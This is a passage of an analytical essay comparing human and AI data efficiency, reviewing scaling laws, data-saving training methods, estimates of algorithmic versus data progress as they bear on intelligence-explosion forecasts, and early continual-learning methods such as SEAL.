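Xu and colleagues found a more basic problem with the formula. It adds the two errors separately, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in small and large models. But when they trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, with many passes over each, extra data helped the larger models more. They proposed a formula in which the two errors interact, and used it to predict the results for 400 million tokens from those for the smaller amounts. Its typical prediction error was about a fifth of the Chinchilla law's.

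Their formula suggests that increasing model size alone will not close the gap. On their fitted curve, an infinitely large model would need only about 10% less data to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens. Frontier models have more to gain from growing, because they have many tokens per parameter, while that smaller model already had 14 parameters per token. But the gains seem to run out once a model is large relative to its data.

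However, all these formulas compare machines with other machines. They describe how data and size trade off under current training methods. A different learning algorithm could follow a different curve, and Patel thinks human learning does.

### Evolution as pretraining

A common objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps a fair count of a person's data would include all the experience of their ancestors.

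Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of anything like pretraining. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. The genome actually fits in about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and two bits are enough to distinguish the four possible letters. Storing even one bit for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times as much. A child must therefore acquire nearly all the detailed settings of its brain after conception.

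This rules out inherited weights, but a short genome could still specify a very good starting point. Patel suggests that evolution found the brain's equivalent of hyperparameters, which control how a network learns, and loss functions, which define what it is trained to do. These could take up little space in the genome and still let the brain learn from much less data. If so, AI researchers need to find something compact, as Byrnes also argues, but finding it may still take a long time.

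Much of people's apparent speed at learning a video game can come from already knowing what objects such as ladders and keys are for. Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game, then changed its graphics so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. When the researchers hid the main visual cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The experiment does not show whether this knowledge came from genes or from childhood experience. The last column of the driving table already includes childhood experience.

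Patel's other reply is that if trillions of tokens of pretraining only make up for what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult does. But developers still need hundreds of experts to teach a model a new skill, while an adult can pick up another programming language without 100 professors.

### Sights, sounds and choosing what to learn

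Words are only a small part of what a child takes in, and if vision is counted, the child receives more data than a language model. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's optic nerves have carried about 1.15 petabytes, or 57 times the volume of a 10-trillion-token text collection. He assumed that each nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest about an eighth of that rate, which would give roughly 140 terabytes, still about twice the volume of Qwen 3's training text.

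Raw volume is a poor measure, though, as Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Someone looking at a computer screen receives an enormous stream of nearly identical images. Attempts to measure the useful content of an image usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and fairly small models can learn from it. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the person receives 10 to 100 billion tokens and the model 10 to 100 trillion, the gap shrinks to a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

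Both writers also point to people who are blind or deaf. Patel says they have the same general intelligence as anyone else, though they may lack skills tied to the missing sense. Gwern says more cautiously that their language skills can suffer but their ability to reason about new problems often remains normal. According to Patel, deaf people who learn language only through signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

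This is strong evidence that no single sense supplies what models lack. It is weaker evidence that physical experience as a whole doesn't matter, because blind people still hear, move and handle things. Gwern notes that training on images or robot data has so far done little to improve how models scale on other tasks. Robots have gained more from language models than language models have from robots. But today's algorithms may be bad at using sensory data, in which case it would still help explain the gap between people and models.

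Children can also choose what to learn by asking questions and trying things out, whereas a model in pretraining reads whatever comes next. In theory, a learner that chooses its examples well can learn exponentially faster. Gwern doubts that children choose well, because they often watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to press buttons almost at random when they explore a new game. His mother told him that he spent weeks jumping into the first pit in the family's first Mario game because he liked the sound Mario made.

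### Replay and imagined practice

The brain replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, so a person may learn from one event many times. Developers usually train a model on most of its text only once. If replay explained the gap in data efficiency, they could close it by training on the same text more times.

Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that four passes or so over the same text can be nearly as good as four times as much fresh text, but the benefit fades after that. Kim and colleagues found that with ordinary settings, too many passes made their models worse on new text because the models memorised the training text. Even with settings tuned to prevent this, the best number of passes was between 8 and 16. Repetition alone therefore cannot replace thousands of times as much text.

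Training on simulated experience has worked better, at least in games. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025, learned to predict what happens in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside its own predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds without ever playing the real game, and outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Most jobs would be harder to learn this way, because *Minecraft* follows fixed rules and the recordings marked the events that should earn a reward. But a hundredfold reduction in data from one change of method is evidence that some of the gap between machines and people comes from the algorithm.

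### Learning in context

Some readers of Dwarkesh Patel's essay thought the comparison unfair. The million-fold figure compares two amounts of data that produced different abilities. Comparing how much data a model and a person need to reach the same loss wouldn't be fair either. People are poor at predicting the next token, and Gwern says that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to be better at it. A model trained only until it matched a person's loss would therefore be much worse than a person at everything else.

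One reader proposed comparing how quickly people and models learn something new, such as an unfamiliar language described in the model's input. Models do well at this. Gwern lists several comparisons in which models look about as efficient as people, including learning a language from a book and learning from about as much text as a child encounters.

Comparing a model that learns from a manual with an adult who learns from a book is fairer than comparing an untrained network with a newborn, because the adult also relies on years of earlier learning. It is also closer to what an AI would have to do in a new job. But the manual must already exist and fit in the model's input, and a few pages must be enough to convey the skill. For other skills, developers go back to using large amounts of data. The data gap between machines and people in a new job is probably much smaller than 50,000-fold,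 but nobody has measured it well.

Another reader pointed out that equal reductions in loss need not bring equal gains in ability. A slightly lower loss might take a model past a threshold beyond which it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. The scaling formulas predict only loss, so they can't rule this out, but no experiment has found such a threshold.

### Training with scarce text and ample computing power

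Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while they could easily collect more. According to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text now grows about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Researchers have begun to ask how good a model can become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power.

Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens, which happens to match Patel's figure for a person. Their baseline already repeated the text and used models far larger than is optimal under the Chinchilla law. Its results stopped improving at about 600 million parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse. They then increased weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With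 this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the baseline.

Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, worked better still. Each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns. Increasing both the size and the number of models gave an estimated limit of 3.17. The baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, which ensembling would reach only with infinitely many, infinitely large models. An actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much text.

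Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can keep much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even when only one model generated the text, a new model of the same size outperformed it.

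Other groups have tried to save data in different ways:

| Work | Real training text | Method | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Strong weight decay, one large model | 2.09-fold measured, 2.29-fold extrapolated |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | The same with ensembles | 3.75-fold measured, 5.17-fold extrapolated |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 billion tokens of maths, added to a pretrained model | Smaller batches, repeated passes, eight models | 17.5-fold |
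| Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) | 100 million tokens | Ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total | 10-fold |
| Xu and colleagues | 200 to 400 million tokens | Hiding random words in the input, on top of strong weight decay | About 1.3-fold, extrapolated |
| Yang et al. (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* | Training runs of up to 1 trillion tokens | Writing new documents from the ideas in old ones | Up to 60% of the gain from 20 times as much text |

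The 17.5-fold saving is the largest, but its baseline was weak. Kim and colleagues compared their ensemble with a model trained on 73 billion tokens of maths with another team's standard settings. In their own training on 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update) was enough to raise average accuracy from 30.6% to 34.5%. The saving would probably have been smaller if the 73-billion-token run had been tuned as carefully.

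Q Labs' result comes from an open contest that fixes the training text, ranks entries by loss and sets no limit on computation. The company reported a tenfold reduction in the data needed within a few weeks of the start. Such fast progress suggests that there were easy gains to find, though entrants who test many ideas against the same score will also pick up a few that work only in that contest.

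Xu and colleagues trained the model to predict both intact text and text with random words missing. Loss fell at every model size, but the effect on useful skills is less clear. The most striking gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so the improved model was only slightly better than chance.

Yang et al. worked at a far larger scale, with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters. They train a model on pairs of related documents so that it learns to write one from the other, then use it to produce new documents for pretraining. If performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, 60% of the gain from 20 times as much text would equal the gain from about six times as much. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) also try to get more from a fixed collection by using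 synthetic text.

The BabyLM contest tests more directly how well models learn from a child's amount of language. It limits training data to about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. Many entrants imitated a child's education by ordering the text from easy to hard. This made little difference, which is some evidence that the order in which children learn things doesn't explain why they need less data than machines.

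These savings shouldn't be multiplied together, because ensembles, weight decay and hidden words all work partly by preventing memorisation, so each leaves less for the others to gain. Kim and colleagues tested their methods only up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves suggest the saving would stay about the same with more text, but a frontier model trains on thousands of times more. The experiments are also too small to show whether a better-trained model learns a new job faster.

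The results are evidence against the idea that current methods are close to a limit. A few researchers with modest resources cut the data needed by a factor of 4 to 10, mostly with techniques that had been around for years. But the savings required extra computation, and Byrnes expects his learner to need little data and little computation. These experiments provide no evidence that such a learner is possible, but they all kept the standard design of language models, so they were unlikely to find one.

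### Gwern's proposal

Gwern suggests, in what he calls a speculative idea, that the brain's size may explain its efficiency after all, provided that a very large network also trains in an unusual way. He starts by doubting that the brain has a special learning rule. Researchers have proposed many rules that living neurons could follow, but none has clearly beaten backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. Human brains also look much like scaled-up versions of other primates' brains.

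His alternative is that memorising gets in the way of understanding. An ordinary language model quickly settles on a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts that predicts its training text well. A better solution that captures the underlying rules may exist, but its weights would be so different that normal training never reaches them. The brain has so many connections and so little data that it might find such a solution. It would remember few details in the process, which could be why people forget most of what they read while language models can recite pages.

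The main precedent is an effect called grokking. Researchers trained small networks on simple arithmetic, and the networks soon memorised all the examples but failed on nearly every new problem. After much more training, some of them suddenly began to solve new problems, because they had moved from memorised answers to a general method. Weight decay made this shift more likely.

Gwern would produce the same effect in a language model by building one with more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion, and training it on about 100 million words of very varied text. He would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. A high rate would knock the model out of its current solution, which he calls catapulting, and a low rate would let it settle into a better one. The model would look like a failure for most of the run, so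 he thinks developers would tend to give up too early.

The scarce-data experiments support part of this, because they also got better results from oversized models, strong measures against memorising and many passes over the data. But their improvements showed diminishing returns and no sudden change. This is only mild evidence against Gwern, since none of the experiments came near the conditions he describes. A person has about 500,000 synapses per word (100 trillion synapses and 200 million words), while Kim and colleagues' largest single model had 7 parameters per token and Q Labs' whole ensemble had 180.

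Gwern suggests cheaper tests. One is to train small models on arithmetic and measure them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, which memorised shortcuts should not solve. If his method works, performance on these problems should improve faster with scale than under standard training, even while average performance is worse. Another is to see whether image classifiers trained this way resist adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that fool a network but not a person. He knows of no other theory that predicts they would.

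The full experiment might not take much computation by current standards. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass of a 100-trillion-parameter model over 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10²² operations. GPT-4's training used enough computation for more than 300 such passes. The model would be hard to store and run, and Gwern expects that finding the right settings by trial and error could take far more computation than the final run. If he is right, the first efficient learner would probably come from a large laboratory and would need far more hardware than the single gaming chip Byrnes imagines.

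People show that human-level data efficiency is possible in principle, as the cortex does in Byrnes's argument. Byrnes takes the gap between people and machines as a sign that a much better algorithm remains to be found, while others take it as a sign that general AI is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap. Both can be right about what is missing, because the gap is a ratio of amounts of data and doesn't measure how much research is needed to close it.

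## Whether past efficiency gains came from better algorithms or better data

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate from past progress. Forecasters estimate how quickly AI software has improved and how quickly research effort has grown, then use these estimates to calculate r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. But nobody observes software progress directly. Researchers infer it from the part of AI's improvement that growth in computing power doesn't explain, which they usually call "algorithmic progress".

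The remainder also includes gains from better training data, some of which developers paid people to write. A lab whose AIs did research on a fixed stock of chips could keep inventing algorithms, but it could not count on getting more data of that kind. A forecast that attributes gains from data or extra chips to algorithms will therefore overstate how fast recursive self-improvement could proceed in such a lab.

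### How researchers measure the remainder

Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by how much less computation it takes to train a model to the same level of ability. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the computation, software has become three times as efficient. In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the published estimates and found that they used two main methods.

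In the simpler method, researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the computation required fell over time. Few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. Extrapolated over a year, a fivefold reduction every month would be a 240-million-fold reduction. The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho used it in his 2024 estimate, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result badly, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

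Ho's list includes two estimates of his own, one by Whitfill and colleagues, and one by Scher.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold (overall guess 20-fold) | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

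Scher used the first method, which measures how quickly later models catch up with an existing ability. Developers who are catching up can train on the leader's outputs, but the leader cannot, so catch-up may be much faster than progress at the frontier.

Efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year if it grows 3-fold annually and 3.3 times if it grows 10-fold. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, using the 10-fold estimate instead of the 3-fold one would roughly double r.

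### Millidge's argument

Ho finds his best guess, a 10-fold gain in software efficiency per year, hard to reconcile with how little language models have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its software should be about a million times as efficient. Its design has several improvements, but they don't seem like enough to explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that much of the remainder comes from better data. He compared Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen 3, which performs far better despite a nearly identical design and training method. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and question-answering data that closely matched the skills benchmarks test. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure web content, such as old forum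 posts, but no benchmark covers this.

Millidge also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI were each earning roughly $1 billion a year, mostly, as far as he could tell, from supplying data to large AI companies. If experts have to supply data for every skill, he thinks progress towards general AI will be slow and expensive, and is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

Ho considers this the best case anyone has made for the importance of data. He finds the point about synthetic data strongest, including distillation from large models into small ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training computation. This looks like a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain if researchers count only the small model's training and leave out the computation used to train the large one.

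Data and algorithms are not always easy to separate. A commenter on an essay by Byrnes noted that AlphaGo Zero generated all its own training games, so its data came from a better algorithm. For takeoff, it is more useful to distinguish data that people had to supply from data that a laboratory can generate with its own computers. Millidge counts both as data progress, but only the data supplied by people would run short in a closed loop.

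### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) divides the improvements into five kinds. He says he has no experience training language models and wrote the essay quickly, so his numbers are rough.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | The Transformer, better optimisers | The Transformer mattered enormously; everything since 2018 adds probably less than 10-fold |
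| Longer inputs | Ways to store the working record in less memory | Probably very important, but hard to measure |
| Fitting software to hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert demonstrations, synthetic data, filtering | Important for useful tasks, size unknown |
| New abilities | Reasoning, images, use of tools | Important, but not a matter of efficiency |

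Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, code that suits the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible. The factor for data is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text.

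Byrnes agrees with Millidge that better data has made models more useful. He disagrees that better data explains Epoch's estimate of 3-fold a year, because that estimate is based on how well models predict text. Thousands of worked maths problems may help a model pass a maths test but will do little to help it predict ordinary web pages. His objection applies less to estimates based on benchmarks, where better data can raise scores directly.

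Ho is also only partly persuaded by Millidge. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so he isn't sure better data explains as much of the gains as Millidge claims.

Byrnes also doubts higher figures from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, but Byrnes suspects that this counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and connecting them all cuts this to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain in software, but an outsider would already have counted the full benefit of the new chips. With a fixed stock of chips, engineers would have no such losses to repair.

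### Gains that grow with scale

Byrnes takes much of his evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They tried to account for Epoch's estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computation each one saved.

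The improvements included newer activation functions (which determine how each artificial neuron responds to its input), methods for keeping the numbers inside a network stable, methods for representing word order, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most saved less than half the computation, and their savings overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer brought a measured gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected if the separate savings had multiplied.

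Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings changed with scale. For each design, they fitted the formula

L − E = A / C^a

where L is again the loss and E its irreducible part, C is the training computation, A is a constant, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly loss falls as computation grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in computation.

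An older Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. So most later changes seem to give about the same saving at any scale, while the move to the Transformer gives a larger saving the more computation a developer uses.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, by calculation instead of experiment. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra computation on larger models and relatively little on more text. The Chinchilla law corrected this in 2022. Following the earlier advice would have wasted more computation as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10²² operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023 (the largest used far more), and estimated the following gains.

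| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. At 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, they think total progress since 2012 could be only about 20-fold. By comparison, hardware following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold over ten years.

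This also explains how efficiency could seem to improve every year without new discoveries. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips, each larger model would have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin, so software would have seemed to keep improving when measured against LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever-larger modern models would gain 63% a year in efficiency measured against LSTMs, but nothing measured against ordinary Transformers.

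Their total is very uncertain because they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still agree with the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. They also found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. In each of these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain.

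Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text and measured only loss, so their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of better data. From other research, they estimate that better data improved efficiency at most threefold, but they consider this highly uncertain and leave it out of their total. Their analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho notes that AI improved a great deal in the year before his review without much growth in training computation. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

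Small experiments could also have missed improvements that only help large models. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, as a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other estimates, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. These disagree, but in each, the gain grows with computation. Filtering out poor text, by contrast, helps small models, but one analysis Forethought cites suggests that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all.

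### What this means for Byrnes's takeoff

Byrnes argues from these results that if language models gained less than 10-fold from improvements made after 2018, researchers must have got close to the best version of the Transformer quite early. He expects the same of a brain-like learner, which would make takeoff sudden. Greenblatt and others instead expect any new kind of AI to need thousands of person-years of improvements before it works efficiently.

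Another reader concluded from the same findings that takeoff would be slower, since they suggest that AIs improving language models on a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of large gains. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different kinds of AI. A brain-like learner might improve quickly once discovered, even if language models could not improve themselves enough to find it.

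Byrnes calls the comparison weak evidence, which seems right. His estimate of less than 10-fold excludes longer inputs, better data and reinforcement learning, all of which took years of work and helped make language models useful. Correcting the advice about model size also took two years, partly because the experiments were expensive. If Byrnes is right that a learner could be trained with very little computation, it would avoid that particular delay.

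### How quickly open models catch up

Patel sees further evidence that data matters in how quickly openly available models catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, measured on an index of ability that combines many benchmarks. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that a competitor can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but cannot see its training tricks or design details. If those hidden details were responsible for most progress, Patel says, catching up would take longer.

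Other explanations fit equally well. Many training methods are not secret. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published detailed descriptions of their models. Once one company has shown that an approach works, others also know what to try. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Ho thinks DeepSeek may have used a lot of distillation, but it also had to make reinforcement learning work.

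The lag could also reflect a difference in computing power. Suppose open developers learned about every improvement at once but trained with half as much computation as the leaders. They would match a leading model once software had become twice as efficient as it was when that model was trained. That would take about 3.6 months if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, and about 7.6 months if it grew 3-fold. The lag would be the same whether the improvements were in data or algorithms.

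It is uncertain how far open models lag. Interconnects puts the lag at about three to seven months since R1, and points out that Epoch's index tests models in simple, standard set-ups without the tools that developers train them to use. On Epoch's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. Open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, even though anyone could collect its answers through a public interface. Something besides the ease of copying answers must therefore have changed since then.

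Even if distillation explains most of the catching up, it shows only that a model's answers contain much of what it has learned, not how the first model learned it. The leader might have paid experts to write demonstrations, or found a better way of generating data by reinforcement learning. A competitor could copy the results either way. The short lag is therefore weak evidence about what a leading laboratory would need to keep improving.

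### A loop with fixed chips and no new human data

Each source of past gains would behave differently in a closed loop.

| Source of past gains | With fixed chips and no new human data |
|---|---|
| Algorithms that help equally at any scale | AI could keep finding them, but the known ones have been small |
| Algorithms that help more at larger scale | Existing ones would stop becoming more valuable; AI could still discover new ones |
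| Better selection of existing text | Could continue until AI had made the best use of the text |
| Data generated by AI | Could continue, at the cost of computing power |
| New demonstrations by people | Would stop |

If most past progress came from the second or last row, r for a closed loop is lower than the usual estimates, which would weaken acceleration or prevent it. How much lower depends on which progress one counts. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' analysis implied that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computation grew. Forethought calculates that it would have doubled about every 13 months with computation held at 10¹⁸ operations. Using the slower rate would roughly halve r. Most of that slower progress still comes from the Transformer, and Byrnes estimates progress since then at about 30% a year. If his estimate is the better guide, r would be about a quarter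 of what a rate of 3-fold a year implies.

Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought suggests that each increase in computing power might make a new set of algorithms worth finding, and that the set available when AI takes over research could be much richer than earlier ones. Larger experiments would also make the best algorithms easier to recognise, since even a clumsy version might show a large gain. On this view, researchers may have had little time to explore what today's scale makes possible, and a million automated researchers could find a lot without more chips. Ho was more doubtful in his review, where he thought people would probably have found large gains already if they were available at a fixed scale, although far more capable researchers might do better.

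If past gains came from better data, that could point to either a fast or a slow takeoff. If most of them came from experts writing demonstrations, a closed loop of AI improving AI would lose its main source of progress, unless AI could produce better data than the experts. If they came from choosing and generating data, AI could do much of this work itself. Ho mentions that building better environments for reinforcement learning might be enough to drive an explosion. He now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before his review, but he still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software becomes 100,000 times more efficient in a year.

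### How to separate data from algorithms

Comparing existing models can't show whether algorithms or data produced the gains, because developers usually change both together. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of the computation. A commenter on Byrnes's essay took this as evidence of a large gain in algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether the algorithm or the data mattered more.

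A better test would train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and data, at several scales. It would score them on useful tasks, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Small experiments of this kind suggest that better data contributed more than better algorithms. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing a 2019 text collection with one from 2025 cut the computation needed about 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 training recipe cut it about 3.7-fold. Changing both improved efficiency by less than 1.6-fold a year, well below the usual estimates. But the tasks were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, small models benefit most from careful selection of text, and some improvements to the recipe matter only in larger runs. The experiments also didn't cover reinforcement learning, which has supplied much of the recent progress.

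Even a much larger version would not fully answer the question about takeoff, because a newer collection combines fresh human writing with better selection. Researchers would also need to hold computation constant, use only human data from before a set date, and measure how much models improved when only the algorithms, the filtering and the AI-generated data could change. If efficiency still rose several-fold a year, a closed loop could plausibly accelerate. A gain of 30% a year would suggest that progress had depended mainly on more chips and more human work.

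## How far continual learning has come, and whether it will arrive at once

A model that kept learning after release would collect new human data as it worked, which a closed loop inside a laboratory could not do. Researchers have made real progress on continual learning since 2025, mostly with small models and short lists of new tasks. None of their published methods comes close to the way an employee learns a job.

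### Why learning after release is hard

One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages skills a model already has. A model stores everything it knows in the same weights. When a developer trains it on legal contracts, errors are measured only on contracts, so nothing stops the changes to the weights from making the model worse at chemistry. Pretraining mostly avoids this by mixing all subjects together.

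Developers can imitate that mixture by replaying old material alongside the new. In experiments reported in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), replaying real data reduced the losses but did not eliminate them, and average scores could hide losses in particular skills. A model can also write its own replay material. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that models forget because they drift away from their pretraining text, and that replaying self-written text can greatly reduce forgetting if the model has room for the new material. But most of that paper's experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task.

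Most jobs also provide little feedback. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a comment in which Greenblatt guesses that people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly, then adjusting a lot each time. AI learns less from each such event. It also can't judge its own work reliably enough to train on those judgments, because training would favour work that it wrongly rates as good. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree and says AI is improving on each.

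Patel adds that feedback can come late. An AI doing a company's taxes might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done them correctly. The commentary replies that such a task consists of small steps that are easy to check. That seems right for tax forms but less so for negotiating a lease.

Separate weights for each user would be expensive. A model the size of Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A server normally loads those weights once and uses them for many customers' requests at the same time, which would not work if every customer had a different version. Low-rank adapters reduce this problem. The developer trains two thin grids containing 2*dr* numbers in total, and adds their product to the original grid of *d* × *d* weights instead of retraining it. With *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, that is 0.4% as many numbers, so each customer's add-on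 would take up roughly half a gigabyte, though it may not be able to learn as much.

According to the commentary, some companies might invest heavily in an AI that knew their business, because they already employ some people for years before making a profit on them.

### Notes, long inputs and updates during use

The simplest method leaves the weights alone and stores text. The model keeps a long record of its work in its input, or writes notes and reads them at the start of the next session. This cannot overwrite an old skill, but the model soon runs out of space. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts a million tokens of input, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads that much in a little over three weeks. At Llama 3 70B's 320 kilobytes per token, the working record of a million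 tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights, though newer designs often need less.

Developers therefore have to shorten the record, which loses information. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, often undoes an improvement they worked hard on together because the session summary left out the reason for it. A code comment giving the reason might prevent this.

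Other skills are harder to put into words. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and gives written instructions to the next, who has never played. The commentary's reply is that AI has advantages those students lack, such as far longer instructions, the ability to build tools, and any number of attempts from the same starting point. This might work even for the saxophone, but someone would have to do the work for each skill, which continual learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

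Lessons last longer if the developer updates the weights. In a crude version, a program collects recent sessions, keeps the ones that went well, trains the model on them, and repeats this every week or every day. Each round can erase some of what the model learned in earlier rounds. Test-time training avoids this by making the change temporary. The model trains briefly on a few examples, answers the question, and returns to its original weights, so it keeps its old skills but loses what it just learned.

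### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model short passages to learn, then asked questions about them without showing the text again. Training on the passage alone barely helped, so they had the model write study notes on what follows from the passage and trained it on those too. They call the system SEAL.

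Reinforcement learning then improved the note-writing. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of notes. A separate copy trained on each set and took a test, and the model learned to write notes like the set that helped most. After two rounds, its notes worked better than those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
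|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

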